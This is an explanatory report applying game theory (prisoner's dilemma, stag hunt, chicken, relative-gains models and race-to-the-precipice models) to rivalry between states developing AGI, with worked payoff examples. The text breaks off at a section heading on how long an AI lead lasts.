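# Fear of a Rival's Dominance and Fear of Uncontrolled AI: How Each Changes the Game Between Rival AI Powers

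## What can rival AI powers choose, and which games follow?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Estimates of how far off it is differ widely, but companies in several countries are openly trying to build it, and their governments have begun to treat it as a matter of national power. These governments may fear that a rival state will build AGI first and use its lead to impose its will. They may also fear that someone, at home or abroad, will build a system that nobody can control, harming every country.

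Fear of the rival is a reason to hurry, and fear of uncontrolled AI is a reason to go slowly. But going slowly gives a country only limited protection if its rival does not do the same, so what a government should do depends on what it expects the other government to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions, and it has a few standard games to compare with the AI race. Commentators often choose the prisoner's dilemma, which is one of several candidates. Which game fits depends on how the two governments value the possible outcomes.

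### Racing and restraint

A simple model of the problem comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two countries each choose between a baseline strategy for developing AGI and an accelerated one, which is quicker because it puts less effort into reducing risk. "Restraint" and "racing" are shorter names for these options. A state that chooses restraint still develops AI and may reach AGI first.

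Most governments do not train advanced AI systems themselves, but they can influence the pace of development. Abraham and colleagues mention the industrial policies, export controls and investment restrictions that successive American administrations have used, and similar initiatives in China and the European Union. In the model, a government that races gives up safety for speed, for example by waiving a test or moving engineers and computing power from checking a system to enlarging it. A government that restrains keeps the test and accepts the delay. Some policy tools do not fit either option well. An export control, for instance, slows the rival without making anyone's own system less safe.

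### Payoffs and equilibrium

Two states that can each restrain or race face four possible outcomes, and game theorists label a state's payoff in each with a letter. R (reward) is its payoff when both restrain, T (temptation) when it alone races, P (punishment) when both race, and S (sucker's payoff) when it alone restrains. The names come from the prisoner's dilemma, as *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* notes. A payoff is a number for how much the government values an outcome, counting everything it cares about or fears.

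An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, written for students of international relations, describes it in terms of best responses, meaning that each side is doing the best it can given what the other is doing. Two states can remain in an equilibrium that both detest, because each knows it would only hurt itself by being the first to change.

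### Two comparisons that sort the games

Comparing T with R and P with S is enough to find the equilibria. If the rival restrains, the state gets R by restraining too and T by racing, so it is tempted to race alone when T is greater than R. If the rival races, the state gets S by restraining and P by racing, so racing is the better reply when P is greater than S.

If we ignore exact ties and equilibria in which states choose at random, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when R exceeds T, because then neither state wants to race alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium when P exceeds S, because then neither wants to be the only one to stop. For one state racing while the other holds back to be an equilibrium, T must exceed R, so that the racer prefers to keep racing, and S must exceed P, so that the other state prefers to keep holding back.

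| | Racing is safer if the rival races (P > S) | Restraint is better even if the rival races (S > P) |
|---|---|---|
| **Temptation to race alone (T > R)** | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Equilibrium: both race | Chicken. Equilibria: one races and the other restrains, either way round |
| **No temptation (R > T)** | Stag hunt. Equilibria: both restrain, or both race | Harmony. Equilibrium: both restrain |

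Researchers who study cooperation call the gap T minus R "greed" and the gap P minus S "fear". *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses these terms but warns that they refer only to differences in payoff, not to anyone's state of mind. The labels could easily mislead when applied to AI. A government that dreads domination has a stronger reason to race against a rival that is racing, which raises "fear". It also has a stronger reason to race against a rival that holds back, since that rival might still win, and this raises "greed". Dread of losing control of AI is not "fear" in this sense.

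In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the payoffs run T > R > P > S. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both inform. Two states with these payoffs both race. Each would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither can bring it about alone.

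**Stag hunt.** Here R > T > P > S. In Rousseau's story, hunters who all keep to their posts catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a small meal and lets the stag escape, leaving those who stayed with nothing. Each state therefore restrains itself if it is confident enough that the other will, and races otherwise. The security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm another, can reduce that confidence.

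**Chicken** has the order T > R > S > P and is usually pictured as two drivers heading straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is worse for both than the shame of swerving. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) gives "Snowdrift" and "Hawks and Doves" as other names for the game. In the AI version, a state would race if its rival held back, but would hold back if its rival were already racing, because a second reckless project would add more danger than protection.

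**Harmony.** Restraint is best whatever the rival does, so no treaty is necessary. Definitions vary. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* requires only R > T and S > P, whereas *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) gives the full order R > S > T > P. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye defines harmony as preferring to cooperate alone over defecting alone (S > T). A state with R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1 would fail Oye's test but still restrain in every case, because its choice depends on how R compares with T and S with P.

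**Deadlock** shares a cell of the table with the prisoner's dilemma because in both games racing is best whatever the rival does. The games differ in how the state ranks R and P. In deadlock the order is T > P > R > S, so the state would rather have both sides race than both sides restrain. A government that saw great benefits in fast AI and little danger could sincerely hold these preferences. Oye gives the Cold War version, in which both superpowers prefer arms racing to arms control, and says that talk of cooperation is then meaningless because there is no joint gain to negotiate over.

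Three of these games can lead two states to race flat out. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In deadlock, both prefer the race to mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, each races because it expects the other to. An observer cannot tell from the race alone which game the states are playing. Oye relays advice from Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, to suspect deadlock when conflict occurs before asking why the parties missed a bargain. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, went further and argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem that scholars had used them to explain. His argument is a fair caution against choosing a game before working out the payoffs, but a weaker objection to using the payoffs to identify the game.

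### How the games came to stand for states

Scholars of international politics were using these games long before anyone applied them to AI. Abraham and colleagues count Thomas Schelling's work of 1960 and Glenn Snyder's of 1971 among the studies that showed how countries can lock themselves into bad outcomes that none can escape alone. Later writers rely most on Robert Jervis's version. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he applied the stag hunt to arms competition, with the stag as disarmament and the lone rabbit as keeping one's weapons while others give theirs up. He distinguished it from the prisoner's dilemma by the states' motives. In the stag hunt a state defects only to protect itself (P > S), whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it also has offensive reasons to defect (T > R).

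Jervis also had evidence that officials sometimes reason this way without help from theorists. In 1903 a British army officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If Britain alone built, he reckoned, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted its money but would otherwise be no worse off than before. He concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice.

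In the notation above, Nicholson estimated T, S and P but never considered R, the case in which neither side builds. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. R is also needed to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because P exceeds S in both, and therefore to tell whether an understanding with Russia would have held up by itself. The argument that a country must build AGI quickly because otherwise its rival will has the same gap. It compares racing with being left behind but leaves out the value of both sides holding back.

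When states play a game once, only the order of the payoffs determines which game it is. Oye adds that a change in the value of an outcome can turn one game into another. He cites Jervis's example of a prisoner's dilemma that becomes a stag hunt when the gains from mutual cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploiting the other side. So there is no fixed answer to which game the AI race is. A government that comes to fear its rival or the technology more changes its payoffs, and may then be playing a different game with the same opponent.

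### A running example

In the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose once whether to race or restrain, at the same time and without knowing the other's choice. AGI is certain to arrive, and exactly one country builds it first. That country gets A, the benefits of developing and using AGI. The other gets B, the value of adopting AGI after its rival has built it. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If one races and the other restrains, the restraining country comes first with probability x, which is between zero and one half.

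If at least one country races, both also lose an amount c. In the RAND model, c covers several dangers: AI that escapes control, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers. It is best to read c as an expected loss, the chance of disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. A one-in-ten chance of losing something worth 10 gives c = 1. Both countries lose c even when the cautious one wins the race, and c is the same whether one country races or both do.

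Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

- If both restrain, each has an even chance of 10 or 2, so R = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- A state that races alone comes first three times in four, so T = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c = 8 − c.
- A state that restrains alone comes first one time in four, so S = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − c = 4 − c.
- If both race, the odds are even again and the danger is there as well, so P = 6 − c.

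| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R = 6 | S = 4 − c |
| **State races** | T = 8 − c | P = 6 − c |

Whatever the rival does, racing raises a state's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, from 50 to 75 per cent if the rival restrains and from 25 to 50 per cent if it races. Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the gain from racing is a quarter of 8, or 2. In general, the gain is k = (0.5 − x)(A − B). It grows with the gap between the prizes and with the head start that racing gives. Adding the same amount to both A and B would not change k.

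Racing gains a state P − S = k if its rival races, and T − R = k − c if its rival holds back. In the first case the state suffers c whatever it does, so only k affects its decision, and it races. In the second, the state would bring c on itself by racing, so it has to weigh c against k. With k = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With k = 2 and c = 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, which is a stag hunt, or what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The game changes from one to the other at c = k.

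When both states race, each has the same even chance as under mutual restraint, and R and P differ only by c. Deadlock therefore cannot arise in this model unless c is negative, meaning that haste is a benefit in itself. The RAND paper sets that possibility aside as implausible. That may well be right about the world, but payoffs represent what a government believes, and an enthusiastic government could believe that haste is beneficial.

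In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues say that chicken can appear if restraint makes a country more likely to come first (x above one half) and coming second is worth more than coming first (B above A). Their own payoffs do not support this. With x = 0.75, A = 2 and B = 10, both factors in k are negative, but their product is still 2, so the four payoffs are the same as before: 6, 8 − c, 6 − c and 4 − c. Second place is now the better outcome, but racing makes second place more likely, so racing still improves a country's chance of the better outcome. If only one of these reversals holds, k is negative and the game is harmony. Chicken is impossible as long as c is positive, because T − R is always less than P − S by c, so T can exceed R only if P also exceeds S. Chicken is possible only if the danger grows when a second state joins the race.

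### What the model leaves out

Each country in the model is a single actor with fixed preferences. Real governments contain ministries, legislatures and armed services that want different things. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist the cancellation of weapons systems, and that leaders in their final term are likely to care less about the distant future than leaders who expect to stay. A state might have the payoffs of a stag hunt in the model and still race because the people who gain from racing are better organised.

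Firms are also missing. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries set the priorities and companies follow them. But AI companies compete with one another within a country, and a government that chooses restraint must impose it on them before it can offer it to a rival; otherwise, it would only be announcing restraint.

With two players, mutual restraint brings c down to zero. If a third country raced, the two that restrained would still face c, and R would be much less attractive. This fits Oye's general finding that cooperation gets harder as the number of parties rises. The RAND paper lists the restriction to two players among its limitations, along with the assumption that speed always helps. It notes that hasty development might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slowed the hasty country down.

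The model's most serious omission is probably uncertainty about the payoffs. In the model, both governments know the values of A, B, x and c and agree on them. But c is among the most disputed quantities in the debate over advanced AI, and A is not much better known. A government unsure whether c is 1 or 3 does not know whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and it cannot find out by studying its rival, because the uncertainty is about the technology. The rival may also have reached a different estimate from the same evidence.

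## What does fear of a rival's dominance do to the payoffs?

With c = 1, the running example is a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the state's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each state gains 1 point by racing if its rival restrains itself and 2 points if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up with 5 points each, when they could have had 6 each by restraining themselves. They get nothing in return for the lost point because their efforts cancel out.

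Trust between the two states would not make restraint the better choice. Suppose a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability q. Racing then has an expected payoff of 5 + 2q and restraint has one of 3 + 3q, so racing is ahead by 2 − q. Even if both leaders promised restraint and each was certain the other would keep the promise (q = 1), each would expect to gain a point by breaking it. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect attempts to coordinate on the slower course to fail in this case.

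Fear of dominance lowers B, the payoff for coming second. B is positive in the RAND model, but a government that expects the winner to dictate to it might put B well below zero. If B falls from 2 to −6 and nothing else changes, the gap between the prizes doubles to 16 and the gain from racing doubles to 4. In the original example, a loss of 3 from catastrophe produced a stag hunt. With the lower B, the same loss produces a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 2, T = 3, P = −1 and S = −5.

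In that calculation the state still cares only about what happens to itself. Some international relations scholars think that fear of a rival also makes a state count the rival's gain as its own loss, even before the rival uses it. If they are right, a shared disaster deters much less than its size would suggest.

### Grieco's penalty for gaps

In the 1980s several scholars, including Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that states could cooperate without a world government. They assumed that each state wanted the largest payoff for itself and did not care what others received. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected from the standpoint of realism, which holds that states must look to their own security because no authority above them keeps the peace. He quotes Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, who held that when insecure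 states could both gain from a deal, they must ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains divide two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

Grieco expressed this as a formula. If a state's own payoff is V and its partner's is W, the state's utility is V − g(W − V), so it loses utility in proportion to any gap in the partner's favour. (Grieco called the coefficient k, but this report uses k for the gain from racing, so it is g here.) He likened g to a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races that measures how strongly a state believes it must match its rival's weapons. He held that g is above zero even between allies.

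Some of his cases do come from friendly states. Studies he cites suggest that European monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany gained too much. Its successor, the European Monetary System, offered special subsidies to attract Italy and Ireland. If unequal gains caused trouble among allies discussing exchange rates, they would probably cause more between military rivals. But such cases may be weak evidence, because a government that cares only about its own payoff will also complain about its share if complaining might get it a larger one.

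Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula implies less concern about relative gains than his argument does. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down an arrangement that benefits its partner more, even when its own gains are large. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60, a gap of 35. If the state gives that gap a weight of g = 0.7, its utility is 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout counts this as a defect, but it means that a state with Grieco's utility weighs gaps against its own payoff, and that enough harm to itself could still deter it.

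### How a shared disaster loses its weight

Grieco's formula is easier to apply to the AI race when rescaled. V − g(W − V) equals (1 + g)V − gW. Dividing by 1 + g does not change which option the state prefers, and it gives V − rW, where r = g/(1 + g). A state with r = 0 ignores its rival's payoff, and a state with r = 1 cares only about the gap. Grieco's state falls between the two, because r stays below 1 however large g becomes.

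Suppose one state races while its rival restrains itself. The state's expected prize rises by k and the rival's falls by k, because any improvement in one state's odds worsens the other's equally. The state counts its own gain in full and the rival's loss at the rate r, so racing is worth k(1 + r) to it. In a disaster, both states lose c, but the state counts the rival's loss as a gain of rc, so its net loss is c(1 − r). The state gains by racing alone as long as k(1 + r) exceeds c(1 − r). With k = 2, the figures are as follows.

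| r | Value of racing, k(1 + r) | Share of the disaster that counts, 1 − r | Catastrophe cost that removes the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 38 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | No cost is large enough |

At r = 1, the size of the disaster doesn't matter, because a loss that hits both states equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. But a much weaker rivalry is enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, this happens once r exceeds (c − k)/(c + k) = 0.2.

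Rivalry also makes an agreement less valuable. Mutual restraint is better than mutual racing by c(1 − r). If c = 3, the difference is 3 when r = 0 and 1.5 when r = 0.5. At r = 1 it is zero, so the states gain nothing from an agreement. Above 1, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is deadlock. For r to be that high, a government would have to be willing to lose a point to make its rival lose less than a point.

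Grieco insisted that his states were "defensive positionalists", which fear falling behind but do not all want to get ahead. His formula, however, also rewards a state for leading. If a state instead suffers a penalty of g times the gap when it comes second and gets no bonus when it comes first, it has less reason to race. Racing alone cuts its chance of coming second from 50 to 25 per cent, and the gap between the prizes is 8, so racing reduces its expected penalty by 2g. The temptation to race then disappears when c reaches 2(1 + g). For g = 1, which corresponds to r = 0.5, this threshold is 4, compared with 6 under Grieco's formula. A defensive state is therefore easier to deter, but it may still want to race against a rival that is holding back. Jervis treated that wish as a sign of offensive motives, but in this case fear alone produces it.

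The harms cancel at r = 1 only if the disaster hurts both states equally. If it does harm c₁ to the racing state and c₂ to its rival, a state gains by racing alone when k(1 + r) exceeds c₁ − rc₂. Even a state that cares only about the gap would not race if the disaster did 10 units of harm to it and 5 to its rival, because the difference of 5 exceeds the 4 it would gain from racing alone. If the harm fell mainly on the rival, the danger would give the state more reason to race. Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their model that one country may be better able than another to push AGI's risks onto others.

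A shared cost can also drop out when nobody cares about gaps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AGI as a race to move first, with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone later. Every player bears the catastrophe, so its cost is the same in each player's payoff and cancels out of the equilibrium condition. The paper concludes that even an existential disaster would not deter deployment, contrary to the reasoning behind mutually assured destruction. In the running example, c also drops out when a state compares P with S. But it still counts in full when a self-interested state compares T with R, so the danger can deter that state if it expects its rival to hold back. At r = 1, c drops out of the comparison of T with R too.

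In discussing geopolitics, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses an expression much like V − rW: a state's utility is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, with ψ above zero. Because ψ multiplies capability rather than payoff, ψ = 0.5 and r = 0.5 describe different states. A catastrophe cost above 6 would deter a state with r = 0.5 from racing alone. But in the paper's expression, a catastrophe doesn't affect a state's utility, however small ψ is, unless it destroys capability. The paper is mainly about the shortage of human capacity to check what AI systems do, and it treats unchecked AI as a systemic danger whose harms firms pass on to society. Its expression for rivalry leaves that danger out and is therefore a poor guide to whether danger would restrain rivals.

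### Two states and many

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted that concern about who gains more hinders cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are many. With many states, two that make a deal may gain very little on each other, but both gain on everyone outside it, and a state that refuses can fall behind those that accept.

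Suppose each state's utility is its own payoff minus r times the average payoff of all the others, and two states make a deal worth 1 to each. With r = 1, neither gains any utility if they are the only states. If there are eleven states, the average payoff of the other ten rises by only 0.1, so each partner's utility rises by 0.9.

Avoiding a shared disaster is different because outsiders benefit too. If all eleven states gain 1, the average rises by 1, and a state with r = 1 is no better off than it was in a world of two. In a project note on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, a researcher disputes Snidal's result for public goods of this kind. The note is based on a master's dissertation and gives no proof, but the arithmetic supports its claim in this case.

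Adding rivals weakens one part of the motive to race. If k stays at 2 and the racer's gain comes equally from all the other states, the loss needed to remove the temptation at r = 0.5 falls from 6 with two states to 4.2 with eleven. It never falls below 4, however many states there are. At r = 1, no loss is large enough, even with more rivals.

### Does a state mind the gap itself?

Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), questioned whether states value relative gains for their own sake. The states in his model want only the best outcome for themselves, but today's gains can help one of them fight the other later. A state may therefore refuse a profitable deal that gives its partner the larger share if war would do little enough harm to be a real option. It can accept the same deal if war would be too harmful for either side to use.

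On Powell's account, r does not belong in the running example. A state fears its rival's lead because of the later harm to itself, and B already includes that harm, so adding a penalty for the gap would count the same fear twice. Without r, a lower B raises k, and with it the catastrophe cost needed for deterrence, but as long as B is finite, some cost is large enough. Only a state that minds the gap for its own sake can reach the point where no catastrophe cost would deter it.

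Grieco was only partly persuaded. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, he called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He was harsher about Snidal, whose assumptions he thought avoided the realist arguments. A table of payoffs cannot decide between realists and liberals. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that a simple model of long-run cooperation gives liberals no way to dismiss realist worries, since a realist can convert the model's absolute gains into relative ones.

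A government's conduct would not easily reveal its motive either. A state that races despite a serious danger may object to its rival's lead itself, fear what the winner would do to it, or doubt that the danger is serious. The first two motives call for different remedies. A credible limit on how the winner could use its lead would raise B and reassure a state that fears the winner's actions, the kind Powell describes. It would do less for a state that objects to the lead itself.

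### When the state might not survive

Few realists would defend r = 1 as a description of real governments. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists do not think states look only at relative capabilities, although states care more about them when a rival is powerful and hostile. In a passage that Grieco cites, Waltz called security the highest end and held that states can safely pursue other goals only if their survival is assured. Lieshout concluded that a state threatened with certain destruction will therefore join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it.

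The same reasoning changes the result for AI. Suppose that if either state races, both are destroyed with probability d. A surviving state values only the gap, but it counts its own destruction as a loss of L, which the rival's destruction does not reduce. If the rival holds back, holding back too gives a gap of 0, while racing gives an expected gap of 4 if both survive. Racing alone is therefore better only while 4(1 − d) exceeds dL. With L = 36, the state stops wanting to race alone once d exceeds 0.1. It would still race against a rival that is already racing, because it faces the danger either way, so the game is a stag hunt.

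A concern for survival does not always favour restraint, though, because a government may regard subjugation as no better than destruction. Suppose coming second means certain subjugation, and the government cares only about avoiding both fates. Under mutual restraint, it has a 50 per cent chance of coming second. If it races alone, its chance of subjugation or destruction is d + 0.25(1 − d), which is below 50 per cent as long as d is less than one third. This government would accept a risk of almost one in three of destroying both countries, although it puts its own survival first and takes no satisfaction in its rival's losses.

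## How decisive must a lead in AI be for fear of dominance to govern the race?

The gain from racing, k = (0.5 − x)(A − B), depends on how much racing changes the odds of winning and on the gap in value between first and second place. The gap is large when a lead in AI is decisive, meaning that the winner could impose its will on the loser. A government gains little from racing if second place is comfortable or if racing barely changes its odds of winning.

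Suppose second place is comfortable, so that B rises from 2 to 8 while A stays at 10. The gap shrinks from 8 to 2, and k falls from 2 to 0.5. With c = 1, the payoffs become R = 9, T = 8.5, P = 8 and S = 7.5. The game is now a stag hunt, although the danger is the same as in the original prisoner's dilemma. Each state would lose half a point by abandoning mutual restraint, but it would still race if its rival did.

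A change in the odds can have the same effect. If B stays at 2 but x rises from 0.25 to 0.45, racing improves a state's chances by only 5 percentage points. Then k is 0.4, and with c = 1 the game is again a stag hunt, even though losing is as bad as before.

A power is still tempted to race alone only if k exceeds c, so the gap between first and second place has to exceed c/(0.5 − x).

| Chance that a lone restrainer comes first (x) | Gap needed for a prisoner's dilemma, c = 1 | Gap needed, c = 3 |
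|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 60 |

With A = 10 and x = 0.25, fear of dominance produces a prisoner's dilemma when B is below 6 if c = 1, but only when B is below −2 if c = 3.

These figures are based on a fixed level of danger. But governments choose how much safety to give up, and they will probably give up more when they are more afraid of coming second. If so, a more decisive lead would make racing more dangerous as well as more tempting.

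### Enmity and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety several teams would sacrifice in a race to build the first powerful AI. A team could be a company or a state. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

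The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e = 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity (e) corresponds roughly to the gap A − B. If a disaster is worth 0 and A = 10, then B = 2 gives e = 0.8 and B = 8 gives e = 0.2. The model caps e at 1, and the paper describes anything higher as hatred so strong that a team prefers disaster to a rival's triumph. But a government that doesn't hate its rival could still set B at −6, which gives e = 1.6, if it expects to be subjugated. The model therefore excludes the governments that most fear dominance.

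The other important number is μ. When it is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ widely, and a team can rarely overtake a better one by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the race depends on which team skimps most on safety, so the teams take no precautions.

Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so the cut gains it 0.008. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so it makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then one half.

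In general, n teams that know nothing about capabilities settle on a safety level of μ/(en), or on complete safety if that figure is above 1. Halving the enmity in the example makes both teams completely safe. With five teams and enmity back at 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

In one of two other cases that Armstrong and colleagues solved, each team knows only its own capability. It then sets its safety at that capability divided by (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3. The weakest teams take the largest risks because they have the most catching up to do.

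If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. If it leads by 0.2 and e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. The second team expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. It does not try to overtake, because it would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it.

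The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the paper's model, lower enmity never increases the danger, and ignorance is always safest. The paper suggested in 2013 that AI researchers were close to ignorance because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Rivals that publish test scores for each new system know much more.

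Whether publicity is worse than secrecy depends on the model's parameters. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when μ is large. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams can be reckless out of fear of each other if their capabilities are close.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous when all teams' capabilities are unknown or all are public. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can either raise or lower the danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. With μ = 5, the same change lowers the chance from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because the best of five teams is seldom weak. The paper recommends building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a related bargain in which the leader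 shares other discoveries with a laggard that stays out of the race.

### When a small edge settles the race

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance. Each of two states again has a score equal to its capability minus its safety, but the higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter m. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 50 per cent of the time if m = 0, 62 per cent if m = 5 and 99 per cent if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

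In the paper, m measures how surely a lead in research brings victory. The paper calls it "decisiveness", but this section calls it "sharpness" to avoid confusion with the value of victory, which the paper represents separately as enmity. In the running example, a sharper race means a lower x, since a state that holds back is more certain to lose.

Sharper races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves the odds of winning by more. Enmity adds to the danger, and sharpness and enmity reinforce each other. In simulations where capabilities were public, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a sharp race can become as dangerous as possible while enmity is still low. Two governments that fear each other only moderately could therefore race recklessly if both thought the slightest lead would decide the outcome.

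In this model, states that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are close and cut corners. In the paper's simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. The disadvantage of openness at high m can be small. At the same settings, the formulas for a race without luck give a 49.5 per cent chance of disaster with or without openness.

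According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a result by Stafford and others that a wider gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high and safer when it is low.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate sharpness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast how long the work would take. The government increased spending enormously, and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. These decisions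 are consistent with the race becoming sharper. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which increased its fear of a German bomb, so we can't tell from this case how much each change influenced the decisions.

The paper's example of secrecy is less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to the paper, this mistaken belief drove a risky American build-up. But by 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. Most of the build-up came after this discovery, with the United States building over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

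### The case that an AI lead would be decisive

A government cannot learn from any of these models how bad second place would be. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with that from nuclear weapons. He wrote that states that have it will wield "complete dominance over those who don't". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain the reasoning behind such claims before disputing them. On this reasoning, AGI could do most human work, and many copies working together could speed up economic growth and invention, which a state could turn into military superiority.

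Others put the stakes almost as high without describing a military mechanism. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes security expert Dmitri Alperovitch's prediction that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the century.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and ask what that would require. Military capability would have to grow very quickly, because if it grew gradually, other states could develop their own systems and roughly keep up. The new capability would also have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The first condition implies that the lead must also last long enough to use, despite the rival's efforts to copy or steal it.

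### How long does a lead last?

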